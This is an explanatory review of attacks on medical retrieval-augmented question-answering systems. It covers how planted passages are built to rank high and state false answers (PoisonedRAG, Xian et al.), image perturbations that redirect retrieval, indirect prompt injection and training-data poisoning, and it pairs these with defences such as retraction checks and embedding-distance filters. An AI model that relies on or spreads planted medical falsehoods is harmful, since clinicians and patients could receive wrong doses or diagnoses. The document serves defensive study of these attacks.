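# Security risks of retrieval-augmented generation for medical question answering

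## How a medical question-answering pipeline works and where an attacker can reach it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems answer a question by looking up material in an external collection and giving it to a language model together with the question. Medical RAG systems search clinical guidelines, research abstracts, textbooks or archives of past X-ray reports. The collection is called the knowledge base, the component that ranks its contents against the question is the retriever, and the model that writes the answer is the generator. In a text-only system, the generator is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Systems that also handle images use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text.

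The answer depends on what the retriever returns, so an attacker who can change the collection, or the words or image used to search it, may be able to change the answer without altering the model. Most experiments on such attacks used models released in 2024 and 2025, so their figures do not describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Why medicine uses retrieval

A model's training stops at some date, but guidelines and drug information keep changing. With retrieval, an operator can add a new guideline to the knowledge base without retraining the model. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one motive for retrieval and accountability as another, because clinicians need to check a recommendation against an authoritative source and a system that has retrieved a document can cite it. Developers also hope retrieval will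 reduce hallucinations, the confident but invented statements that language models sometimes produce.

Retrieval often helps, but unevenly. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 board-style cardiology questions, with and without access to 123 guideline and textbook documents. Accuracy rose for all 14 models, and the gain was statistically significant for nine. The small model Llama 3.1 8B gained 32.6 percentage points and reached 57.5%, while DeepSeek R1, already the best at 86.9%, gained about one point. Expert reviewers have also found set-ups in which retrieval made answers worse.

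### From the X-ray to the answer

Suppose a doctor uploads a chest X-ray and types "Is there a pneumothorax?" A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The knowledge base holds image-report pairs, which are past X-rays stored with their radiologists' reports.

Before any question arrives, the operator runs every stored item through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, its embedding. Similar items get embeddings that lie close together. The doctor's X-ray goes through an encoder too, which gives an embedding $e$. The retriever compares $e$ with the embedding $z_j$ of each stored item, usually by cosine similarity:

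$$\operatorname{sim}(e,z_j)=\frac{e\cdot z_j}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, and their lengths make no difference. From a knowledge base of $N$ items the retriever keeps the top-k, the $k$ items that score highest:

$$\mathcal{K}_r=\{\,j\in\{1,\dots,N\} : \operatorname{sim}(e,z_j)\ \text{is among the } k \text{ largest}\,\}$$

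Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the X-ray's embedding is (3, 4), and the knowledge base holds report A at (6, 8), report B at (4, 3) and report C at (−4, 3). Their similarities to the X-ray are 1, 0.96 and 0, so with $k=2$ the retriever returns A and B. If someone adds report D at (5, 7), its similarity is 0.9997, and the retriever returns A and D instead. Report B is still in the knowledge base, unaltered, but the generator doesn't receive it. An attacker can therefore keep genuine evidence from the generator without deleting it, by planting material that ranks higher.

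The choice of $k$ determines how much of the evidence one planted item makes up. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) passed three passages to the generator, and Kim and colleagues passed sixteen. *MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) varied the number. It compared each similarity score $S_i$ with the next one down and cut the list where $\log(S_i/S_{i+1})$ exceeded a threshold, because scores tended to fall sharply at some point, after about the ninth item in the paper's example. This rule discards weak matches but does not protect against a planted item that matches well.

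Some pipelines re-rank what they retrieve. In the system that Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built and attacked in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, a vision-language model scores each retrieved pair for relevance to the doctor's image and question, and only the highest-scoring pairs move on to the next step. Zuo and colleagues warn that planted material may still score highly if it imitates medical phrasing or image structure. This is to be expected, since a false report about pneumothorax is still relevant to a question about pneumothorax.

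The software then assembles the prompt, the complete input to the generator, from the operator's standing instructions, the surviving reports, the doctor's question and the X-ray. The retrieved text can outweigh the picture. Xia and colleagues examined this in two tests, neither involving an attack, on LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical vision-language model, with a collection of eye images. In the first, they replaced the image in the question with one from a different case, overlaid with heavy random noise. When they added reports retrieved with the original image, the model correctly answered 55.08% of the questions it had got wrong with the replacement image alone. Those correct answers could hardly have come from the replacement image. The second test showed that retrieval can also introduce errors. Of the questions that the model had answered correctly without retrieved reports, it got 43.31%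 wrong once it received them.

### How images and text come to share one space

To search reports directly with an X-ray, a system needs embeddings in which images and texts are comparable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, showed how to train them from the reports that radiologists write anyway. One encoder handles images and another handles text, and both produce lists of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ true pairs, image $v_i$ with text $u_i$, and computes for each image

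$$\ell_i^{(v\to u)}=-\log\frac{\exp(\langle v_i,u_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(\langle v_i,u_m\rangle/\tau)}$$

where the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The calculation amounts to a multiple-choice test: which of the $N$ texts belongs to this image? An encoder that rated all texts alike in a batch of 512, the size that Xia and colleagues used, would get a loss of $\log 512$, or about 6.2. Training lowers the loss by moving true pairs together and mismatched ones apart. A second loss runs the test in the other direction, from text to image, and the method minimises a weighted average of the two.

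Zhang and colleagues trained their chest encoder on about 217,000 image-text pairs. CLIP, a general image-text model that many medical retrievers are based on, uses a simplified form of the same procedure. After this training, an X-ray with a pneumothorax should lie near the sentences that radiologists write about pneumothorax. But the loss only rewards pairings found in the training data and does not measure whether a new report is true of a new patient, so high similarity is evidence only that an item is on topic.

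### Text-only and multimodal systems

A text-only system follows the same steps. Sivakumar and colleagues, for example, split their documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with an overlap of 100 tokens, and combined embedding search with keyword matching. Keyword matching matters in medicine because an exact drug name or abbreviation may determine which passage is the right one.

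Multimodal systems differ in what they store and what they compare. Most early ones used the patient's image to find similar reports, according to *HeteroRAG* (2025), while a newer group also retrieves medical documents. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that match the patient's image against stored images and return the text that accompanies the closest ones. The text doesn't affect the ranking, so an attacker can use an image to get an entry retrieved and put the harmful content in the attached report. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacked systems that compare the patient's image with stored text in a shared embedding space.

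### One stream of instructions and documents

The operator of the pneumothorax system trusts its own instructions but has no particular reason to trust every retrieved report, and the generator receives both as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with database software, where a properly written query keeps a user's entry as data whatever characters it contains. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, including any label such as "retrieved documents begin here". The label makes the model more likely to treat the documents as intended, but does not enforce it.

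This allows prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct it. The injection is direct if the text is in the user's message and indirect if it is in retrieved material.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models distinguish instructions from the text they are asked to process. The researchers inserted a harmless extra request, such as asking for the name of a group of crows, into either the instructions or the text. If the word "murder" appeared in the output, the model had carried out that request. Across 9,160 such cases, none of the models, all from 2024 or earlier, achieved high separation. Careful prompt wording and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the architecture to rotate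 the embeddings of data tokens, so that the same word is represented by different numbers in a document than in an instruction. Even with perfect separation, a model could still base its answer on a false radiology report, because the report contains no instruction and the model would treat it as data.

### Where an outsider can get in

The knowledge base is the part of the pipeline most exposed to attackers. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker places false or misleading material there so that the system retrieves it and relies on it. Zuo and colleagues assume a "semi-open" collection, which takes in periodic updates from users or automated feeds. Their attacker cannot edit the collection directly or see the model's internals, but submits false image-report pairs through the regular update channel.

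Poisoning a knowledge base differs from poisoning a model's training data. Training-data poisoning changes the model's parameters, so the effect can appear even when no document is retrieved, and deleting the source afterwards does not undo it. Knowledge-base poisoning does not change the parameters. The false item affects an answer only when the retriever selects it, and once the operator finds it and removes it from the index, later searches cannot return it. The two attacks can overlap when a hospital trains its retriever on the archive it searches.

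The user's text is the second place an attacker can reach the pipeline. Anyone with an account can type a direct injection, and an honest user may paste in a letter or web page that contains one. Shang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't reach the operator's instructions and can alter only the user's image. The attacker adds a perturbation, a small, bounded change to the pixels meant to alter the embedding without visibly altering the picture. In the running example, the doctor would still see the same X-ray, but the retriever would look up reports about some other condition. The attacker may even be the patient. Shang and colleagues suggest that one motive is to fabricate evidence of misdiagnosis for claims against hospitals or insurers.

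All these routes damage input integrity, the property that the question, image and retrieved material are authentic, unaltered and fit to rely on.

### What attackers know and what they want

A white-box attacker can see a model's internal parameters and calculate which change to an input will affect the output most, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A pipeline contains several models, and an attacker may have different access to each. Yang and colleagues give their attacker no access to the generator's parameters, but in one version of the attack they give full access to the retriever's image encoder. In their black-box version, the attacker estimates how to change the image by trying many slightly altered versions, which requires a similarity score for each one. A hospital interface that returns only a written answer would not provide that score, but an attacker who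 knew which encoder the hospital used and could run a copy could compute it.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker must know users' questions in advance. An attacker who expects "Is there a pneumothorax?" can prepare material for that query, while a query-agnostic attack has to work without such knowledge. Yang and colleagues argue that the query-agnostic case is the realistic one, and that attacks designed around known questions become substantially weaker when the questions are unknown. Their own attacker does need a sample resembling the contents of the knowledge base, which they think can be obtained by querying the system.

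Attackers differ in their aims. Shang and colleagues' attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as "pneumonia" for a benign image, while Zuo and colleagues' attacker wants to worsen retrieval and make answers less accurate in general. Others want the patient records in the knowledge base and may not care what diagnosis the system gives. Because the aim determines what counts as success, attack success rates (the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion) are rarely comparable across experiments.

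### The datasets

The experiments draw on a handful of public collections:

- **IU-Xray** contains 7,470 chest X-rays and 3,955 associated radiology reports from two hospital systems in Indiana, according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*.
- **MIMIC-CXR**, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, introduced, covers 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 emergency patients at a Boston hospital.
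- **MedQA** consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations.
- **PubMedQA** offers 1,000 expert-labelled questions about biomedical abstracts, with "yes", "no" or "maybe" as the answer.
- **The TREC Health Misinformation collections** come from a series of search-engine evaluations and use web crawls for 2019 and 2021 and a crawl of news sites for 2020, as Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, explain. Each 2021 topic pairs a health issue with a treatment, and the TREC organisers count incorrect documents as harmful, where an ordinary search test would merely count them as irrelevant.

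## How false material enters the knowledge base and how it is vetted

In the worked example above, report D could push a genuine report out of the results because someone had added D to the collection. Zuo and colleagues assume a "semi-open" setting, in which outsiders can submit material through regular updates. They tested this assumption only in a simulated environment, not in a deployed hospital system. Whether it is realistic depends on who supplies the collection.

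### Who can write to each kind of knowledge base

| Knowledge base | Who can add or change material | How well "semi-open" fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of guidelines | The operator's editors, and the bodies that write the guidelines | Poorly. An outsider needs a stolen account or help from an insider. |
| A hospital's own records | Clinicians and scanners; indirectly, patients and other hospitals whose letters and images staff import | Partly. Outside material does arrive, but normally in one patient's file. |
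| Automatically updated literature | Anyone who can publish in an indexed journal or on an indexed preprint server | Well for text, though the attacker can't choose when the feed picks it up. |
| Open web | Anyone | The web is more open than the assumption requires. |

The assumption that an attacker can add material to the knowledge base is least plausible for image-report pairs, which Zuo and colleagues planted. A pair would normally have to come through a hospital's imaging archive, and few hospitals have an obvious reason to let strangers add to their archives. The assumption is more plausible if several hospitals pool their archives or if the operator downloads a public image collection.

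Companies that sell answer tools to clinicians mostly say their tools draw on closed or selected collections. UpToDate Expert AI answers only from UpToDate's own peer-reviewed articles, according to *Clinical intelligence for the entire care continuum*, a page by UpToDate's publisher, Wolters Kluwer. About 7,600 practising clinicians write the content. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* also describes the tool as closed off from the wider web.

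OpenEvidence, a rival tool for health professionals, draws on a much wider literature. The company stated on an older version of its website that its data came from peer-reviewed studies in leading medical journals. It has announced an agreement with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its app listing names the journal *JAMA* and the cancer-guideline publisher NCCN as further content partners. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* lists its coverage as over 35 million PubMed publications. The same page quotes a librarian, Michelle Kraft, who could not assess the tool's sources because access requires the identification number that US health professionals hold. The company says more than 40% of US physicians consult the tool daily, a figure repeated in the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. A false item in its collection could therefore reach many clinics quickly.

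Research systems often combine collections that are vetted very differently. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain*, searched 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, the titles and abstracts of 23.9 million PubMed papers, and 1.3 million proprietary books and documents. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. In a mixed collection, an attacker needs to get false material into only the least strictly vetted source, unless the retriever gives more weight to better sources.

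### Routes in

A user can unknowingly add false material by saving an inaccurate PDF in a shared folder that the system indexes overnight. Automated feeds have a similar weakness, because they copy whatever their sources publish and no one at the hospital reads new items before the retriever can return them.

The cheapest way to get false material into the scientific literature is to post a preprint, a paper put online before peer review. Another is to publish in a predatory journal, which charges authors a fee and does little or no genuine review. A paper in such a journal has the format of any other article, with an abstract, references and a permanent identifier, so software that checks only the format will accept it.

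Retracted papers usually enter the knowledge base without malicious intent. The operator indexes a paper that looks sound, the journal later retracts it, and the copy in the knowledge base remains unchanged.

An attacker can use a stolen account to get into even a closed collection. If the attacker logs in as an editor of a guideline set and changes a dose, the system records an authorised edit. The same can happen in a hospital archive if the attacker has a clinician's login. Attackers may also hide instructions to the model in a document that looks harmless to people, which is a separate problem from false medical content.

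### An invented eye disease

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts a clear case of invented medical material reaching chatbots. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text on the web ends up in a model's answers. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", a condition of the eyes and eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up.

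In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some prompts named the disease and others only asked about discoloured eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described symptoms alone, bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions that the answers covered first.

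She designed the experiment around training data, but the answers appeared within months of the posts. Developers usually take longer than that to train and release a model, so live web search probably supplied some of the answers. Neither account separates the two routes, so the case is only partial evidence about retrieval.

The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. They described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited a source for it. *Cureus* published the article on 27 November 2024. Its editor-in-chief retracted it on 30 March 2026 because it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease (*Retraction*, 2026). Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra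 disagreed with the decision.

During those sixteen months, a knowledge base restricted to peer-reviewed articles could have included the claim from a trusted journal. Deleting the two preprints, as the preprint server eventually did, would not have helped, because the claim now had a second source.

The hoax also shows how a warning can get lost during indexing. Osmanovic Thunström put the admission that the study was invented in its methods section. A system that indexes only titles and abstracts, as Li and Zhu's did with PubMed, would miss it. A system that splits full papers into chunks may retrieve the chunk describing the symptoms without the one containing the admission.

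### Retracted papers in chatbot answers

Several teams have measured how AI tools handle retracted papers. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They made five requests to each tool about each of 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. They first asked for an overview of the paper's topic and for relevant articles on it, without naming the paper. They then asked for a summary of the paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why.

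ChatGPT 5 did best, giving five correct answers out of five for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do this for any paper. On the topic requests alone, Copilot presented a retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases and SciSpace in 8. Labenbacher and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suspect that some research tools search static databases that their operators seldom synchronise with PubMed or with publishers' retraction records.

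Labenbacher and colleagues analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only medicine. In a preprint of the study, they reported that it answered all five requests correctly for 2 of 13 papers. This result may overstate the risk to patients. The tool did well on the topic overviews and poorly on identifying papers as retracted, and a system that had deleted a retracted paper might also be unable to explain the retraction. The overview score is the better guide to what a clinician asking an ordinary question would see.

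A second study aimed its questions directly at withdrawn work. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted stem-cell papers and turned the conclusion of each into a question of the form "Which study concludes that…?":

| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that recognised the retraction | Answers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
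| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

One passage of the paper gives 53 instead of 69 for Grok 3, without explanation. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it mostly invented references, so the low count does not indicate caution. The questions were close to requests for the retracted papers, so the first column does not show how often an ordinary user would meet one. The second column is more informative. On these figures, ChatGPT-4o gave no warning in about 28 of 74 cases, and Grok 3 gave none in 37 of 69.

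Operators can't rely on the generator to flag a withdrawn paper, even when they give it the paper itself. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Thelwall and colleagues submitted 217 articles to ChatGPT 30 times each and asked for an evaluation. All the articles had been retracted, placed under an official expression of concern, or criticized online, but none of the 6,510 evaluations mentioned this. The model was GPT-4o mini, according to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database.

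### Deliberate poisoning

Bixonimania was a deliberate hoax, but it targeted chatbots in general and was marked as fake. The retracted papers got into answers without anyone attacking the systems. As of October 2026, no deliberate poisoning attack on a deployed clinical RAG system appears to have been publicly documented. This is weak reassurance, because a hospital would have to notice that an answer was wrong, trace it to a document, and then find out that someone had planted the document on purpose. Few systems keep the records needed for that, and a hospital that did find an attack might not publish it.

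The best-known experiment on deliberately planting false medical information concerns training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public dataset used to train language models. They had a language model write false medical articles, mixed these into the data and trained new models on it. In one test they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful output rose by 4.8%. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost roughly five dollars to generate. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the damage.

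The 0.001% figure does not apply to a knowledge base, because a false document there competes only for the top-k places on one question, whereas in training it competes with everything else the model learns from. A single document may therefore be enough, however large the collection is. The experiment does show that an attacker can cheaply produce plausible medical falsehoods in bulk, which applies to both kinds of poisoning.

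Alber and colleagues also tested a defence based on a biomedical knowledge graph, a network in which medical concepts are joined by known relations, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their software picks out the medical claims in a model's answer, looks for each one in the graph, and flags the passage if it can't find a match. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall $R$, the share of harmful passages that the screen catches, with precision $P$, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

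$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.857\times0.919}{1.838-0.857}\approx0.80$$

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm.

An operator could run the same screen on documents before indexing them, though Alber and colleagues measured its performance on model answers. False alarms would then matter more, because harmful documents should be much rarer in a hospital's feed than in a test set. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 incoming documents are harmful, and that the screen catches 92 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, a rate assumed here for illustration. Reviewers would get 4,995 false alarms, or about 54 for each harmful document caught.

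The screen also depends on what the graph contains. A genuine new discovery may look false because the graph doesn't include it, while a false statement about one patient, such as "this patient has a pneumothorax", may pass because it contradicts no general medical fact.

### Checks before indexing

An allow-list, a list of approved sources, is the simplest check. The software indexes only material from those sources. This would have kept out the bixonimania blog posts, but would have let in the article by Banchhor and colleagues if *Cureus* had been on the list. The operator also has to decide what counts as a source. Approving a whole database such as PubMed means trusting every journal in it.

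Hashes and signatures show whether a document has changed and where it came from. A hash function turns a file into a short string, and changing one character of the file almost certainly produces a different string. The operator stores the string when it accepts the document and recalculates it later. If the two strings differ, the file has changed. This comparison cannot detect false information that was already in the document when the operator accepted it.

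A publisher signs a document digitally by applying a secret key to the document's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone holding the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that its contents are true. A journal's signature on a fraudulent trial is as valid as its signature on a sound one, and a thief who gets the key can produce valid signatures for any file.

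A hash or signature also protects only the data it covers. If a hospital signs images and reports separately, an attacker can attach a genuine report to the wrong image and both signatures will still be valid. The hospital therefore needs to sign the image, the report, and the patient and study identifiers together. Checking the original file doesn't protect the text chunks and embeddings in the index, which someone with write access to the index can change without altering the file.

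Version history records who changed a document, when, and what it contained before. An editor can compare versions and notice that a dose has changed from 5 mg to 50 mg, and the operator can restore the earlier text. The record will name the wrong person if the attacker used a stolen account, and it does not help if the first version was false.

Retraction checks match each paper's identifier against a list of withdrawn papers. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend live checks against PubMed's retraction notices or Crossref, the registry of identifiers for scholarly publications. The software has to repeat the check for as long as the paper stays in the collection. A check in 2025 would have found nothing wrong with Banchhor and colleagues' article, because the retraction notice is from 2026. The notice is a separate record with its own identifier, so the software must also link it to the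 article. It must then mark every chunk as retracted, because the retriever may return a chunk from the discussion section without the title.

Retraction checks miss false papers that no one has withdrawn, preprints that disappear without a formal notice, and reviews and guidelines that look sound but rely on a retracted trial. Labenbacher and colleagues point out that withdrawn papers can still matter for historical or methodological questions, where labeling them clearly may serve users better than deleting them.

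Expert review is the only one of these checks in which a person judges whether the content is true, and it is hard to scale. If UpToDate's 7,600 clinicians divided up the 23.9 million PubMed records in Li and Zhu's collection, each would have more than 3,100 to read. Reviewers also make mistakes. Three authors and a journal's peer reviewers let through the reference to bixonimania, although they could have seen that the cited preprint was a joke by opening it. A practical compromise is to send specialists the riskiest new documents first, such as those that change a dose or contradict existing guidance.

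Quarantine keeps new material in a separate index that the system does not search when answering clinicians' questions. During the delay, the operator can run the other checks, apply statistical filters for unusual items, and compare answers to a set of test questions with and without the new documents. A planted document that affects only a rare question will probably pass, because the test set is unlikely to include that question. Quarantine also delays urgent material such as drug-safety warnings, so operators need a faster route for it, which attackers may also try to use.

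When a false document gets past vetting, the operator must delete the file and all chunks, embeddings and saved answers derived from it, and block the document's identifier so that the next automatic update does not restore it. The operator should not block the keyword "bixonimania", because that would also remove articles explaining that the disease is invented. The operator must then look for other documents that repeated the false claim and for patients whose clinicians received an answer based on it. Finding these patients is possible only if the system logged which chunks it gave the generator for each question.

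## How a planted text passage gets retrieved

A false passage that gets past vetting can change an answer only if it ranks in the top-k for a question someone asks and leads the generator to the wrong answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

### The two-part passage

A planted passage must rank high enough to be retrieved and must lead the generator to give the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question "What is the maximum daily dose of this drug?" would rank very high, but it contains no dose. A passage that states a false dose without echoing the question might lead the generator to repeat it, but could rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted passage from two parts. The first makes the passage resemble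 the expected question, and the second states the false answer in ordinary prose. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question itself as the first part, while an attacker with white-box access can compute text that matches the question more closely.

The experiments used three general-knowledge collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, none of them medical, with 100 factual questions for each. Five passages were planted per question, and the retriever returned five passages ($k=5$). An attempt succeeded if the attacker's chosen answer appeared in the output. When PaLM 2 generated the answers and the attacker had no access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. The often-quoted figure of about 90% comes from these experiments. It is now a historical result because it concerns PaLM 2, GPT-4 and other models of that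 generation.

Comparison attacks on one collection, Natural Questions, show why both parts matter:

| What the attacker planted | Planted passages retrieved | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

The retriever returned the false statement fairly often even without the first part, because a text about the right subject already resembles the question. On HotpotQA, another of the collections, it returned 99% of the statements that had no first part.

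The 97% also depends on how many passages the attacker planted. The attacker planted five passages, and the retriever returned five passages per question. Since 96% of the planted passages were retrieved, the generator received an average of 4.8 false passages out of five, and almost no genuine evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

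### A worked example with a drug dose

Suppose a pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug. Three genuine passages, A, B and C, give it as 40 mg and have similarity scores of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.61 with the question. An attacker plants passage P, which gives it as 400 mg and scores 0.70. The highest-scoring passage after these four is about storing the drug and scores 0.48. The scores are invented.

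With $k=3$, the generator receives P, A and B. Passage C drops out, and one false dose stands against two correct ones. With $k=5$, it receives P, A, B, C and the storage passage, so the false dose stands against three. The attacker can respond by planting more passages, each scoring just under 0.70:

| Planted passages | $k=3$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 false, 2 correct | 1 false, 3 correct, 1 irrelevant |
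| Two | 2 false, 1 correct | 2 false, 3 correct |
| Five | 3 false | 5 false |

If false passages have to outnumber genuine ones to change the answer, raising $k$, the number of passages retrieved, from 3 to 5 stops an attacker who planted two passages but not one who planted five. It also helps only if the collection holds more genuine passages to retrieve. For a rare drug with a single genuine passage, a larger $k$ mostly adds irrelevant text. Generators do not simply give the answer that most passages support, so this rule is only a rough guide.

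### Poisoning medical collections

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the retrieval condition on medical material. They tested 225 combinations of three collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted information. The collections were medical textbooks (about 126,000 passages), the clinical reference StatPearls (about 301,000) and a random sample of two million PubMed abstracts. The retrievers were Contriever, a general model; SPECTER, trained on scientific papers; and MedCPT, trained on biomedical searches.

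Each planted document consisted of a medical question followed by the attacker's text. The text could be a made-up diagnosis, someone's contact details or, in one example, a description of the clothes people wear on a Dutch national holiday. Xian and colleagues call the attack "universal" because almost any text can be attached, but the attacker still has to anticipate the question.

An attempt counted as successful if the planted document ranked in the top two for its question. Success rates ranged from 0.58 to 1.0. They were at least 0.95 for the long case descriptions in MedQA, but between 0.58 and 0.64 for the short yes-or-no questions in BioASQ when searched with Contriever. Length may explain this difference, since MedQA questions average 177 tokens and BioASQ questions 17, and attaching text to a long question changes its meaning less. Xian and colleagues explain the high rates on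 PubMedQA the same way, but the explanation fits badly there because, by their own count, PubMedQA questions average only 24 tokens.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of a question. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions before the search, the retrieval success rate for planted passages in the textbook collection still ranged from 0.52 to 0.98. This matters in medicine because many people ask about the same doses and interactions in similar words. However, a retrieved passage doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. For example, a passage about Dutch clothing could take one of the top two places in the results without misleading anyone about a dose.

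### Why a passage containing the question ranks so high

Write $f(q)$ for the embedding of a question $q$, and $f(q\oplus p)$ for the embedding of the same question with text $p$ attached. Xian and colleagues found that when $p$ has little to do with $q$, attaching it moves the embedding mostly at right angles to $f(q)$:

$$f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)+v,\qquad f(q)\cdot v\approx 0$$

Their retrievers rank by inner product, which multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. A shift at right angles leaves that score almost unchanged:

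$$f(q)\cdot f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)\cdot f(q)$$

The planted document therefore scores about as high against the question as the question does against itself. For example, if the question's embedding is (2, 0) and attaching text moves it to (2, 1), the inner product with the original question is 4 both before and after.

Genuine passages score much lower because a passage that answers a question is seldom worded like the question. For Contriever on the textbook collection, the embeddings of the five best genuine passages were at an average angle of about 70° to the question's embedding. In the example, a genuine passage at that angle, with an embedding as long as the question's, would score about 1.4, compared with 4 for the planted document. MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches, narrows the gap, with angles of 41° to 53°, but not enough to stop the attack.

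The argument is weaker for systems that rank by cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length. If the attached text moved the question's embedding from (2, 0) to (2, 4), its inner product with the original embedding would still be 4, but the cosine would fall from 1 to 0.45. A genuine passage at 50° to the original question has a cosine of 0.64 and would rank higher.

### Detecting planted documents by their embeddings

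Xian and colleagues also used this geometry for defence. The operator collects clean documents that answer the questions it wants to protect, and calculates the mean $\mu$ of their embeddings and their covariance $S$, a table of how the embeddings vary in each direction and together. A new document with embedding $X$ gets the score

$$s(X)=(X-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_\beta^{-1}\,(X-\mu),\qquad \Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)S+\frac{\beta\operatorname{Tr}(S)}{d}I$$

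This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $X$ lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose clean documents vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A document 5 units from the mean scores 0.25 in the first direction and 25 in the second. The terms with $\beta$ keep the calculation stable when embeddings have many dimensions ($d$) and there are few clean documents.

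The operator rejects anything that scores above the 95th percentile of the clean set. With MedCPT and SPECTER, the filter caught over 98% of planted documents, while a simpler check of embedding length caught fewer than half. With Contriever, both methods caught over 95%. The filter also removed more than 95% of passages made with PoisonedRAG.

The threshold is set so that about 5% of the clean reference documents score above it. If the same rate held across the two-million-abstract PubMed sample, the filter would reject about 100,000 genuine abstracts. It might reject documents on subjects missing from the clean set more often. Xian and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter and wrote passages to pass it.

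### Whether planted text surfaces under ordinary questions

Zou and Xian designed each planted text around a question and then asked that question or a close variant. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted instructions to the model instead of false facts, in 11 standard search collections that included news, finance and scientific abstracts. When they did not optimise the planted text for retrieval, it never appeared in the results for ordinary questions. Many earlier demonstrations of prompt injection had avoided this obstacle, for instance by testing on a collection with only one malicious document or by having the user ask the assistant to read the latest email.

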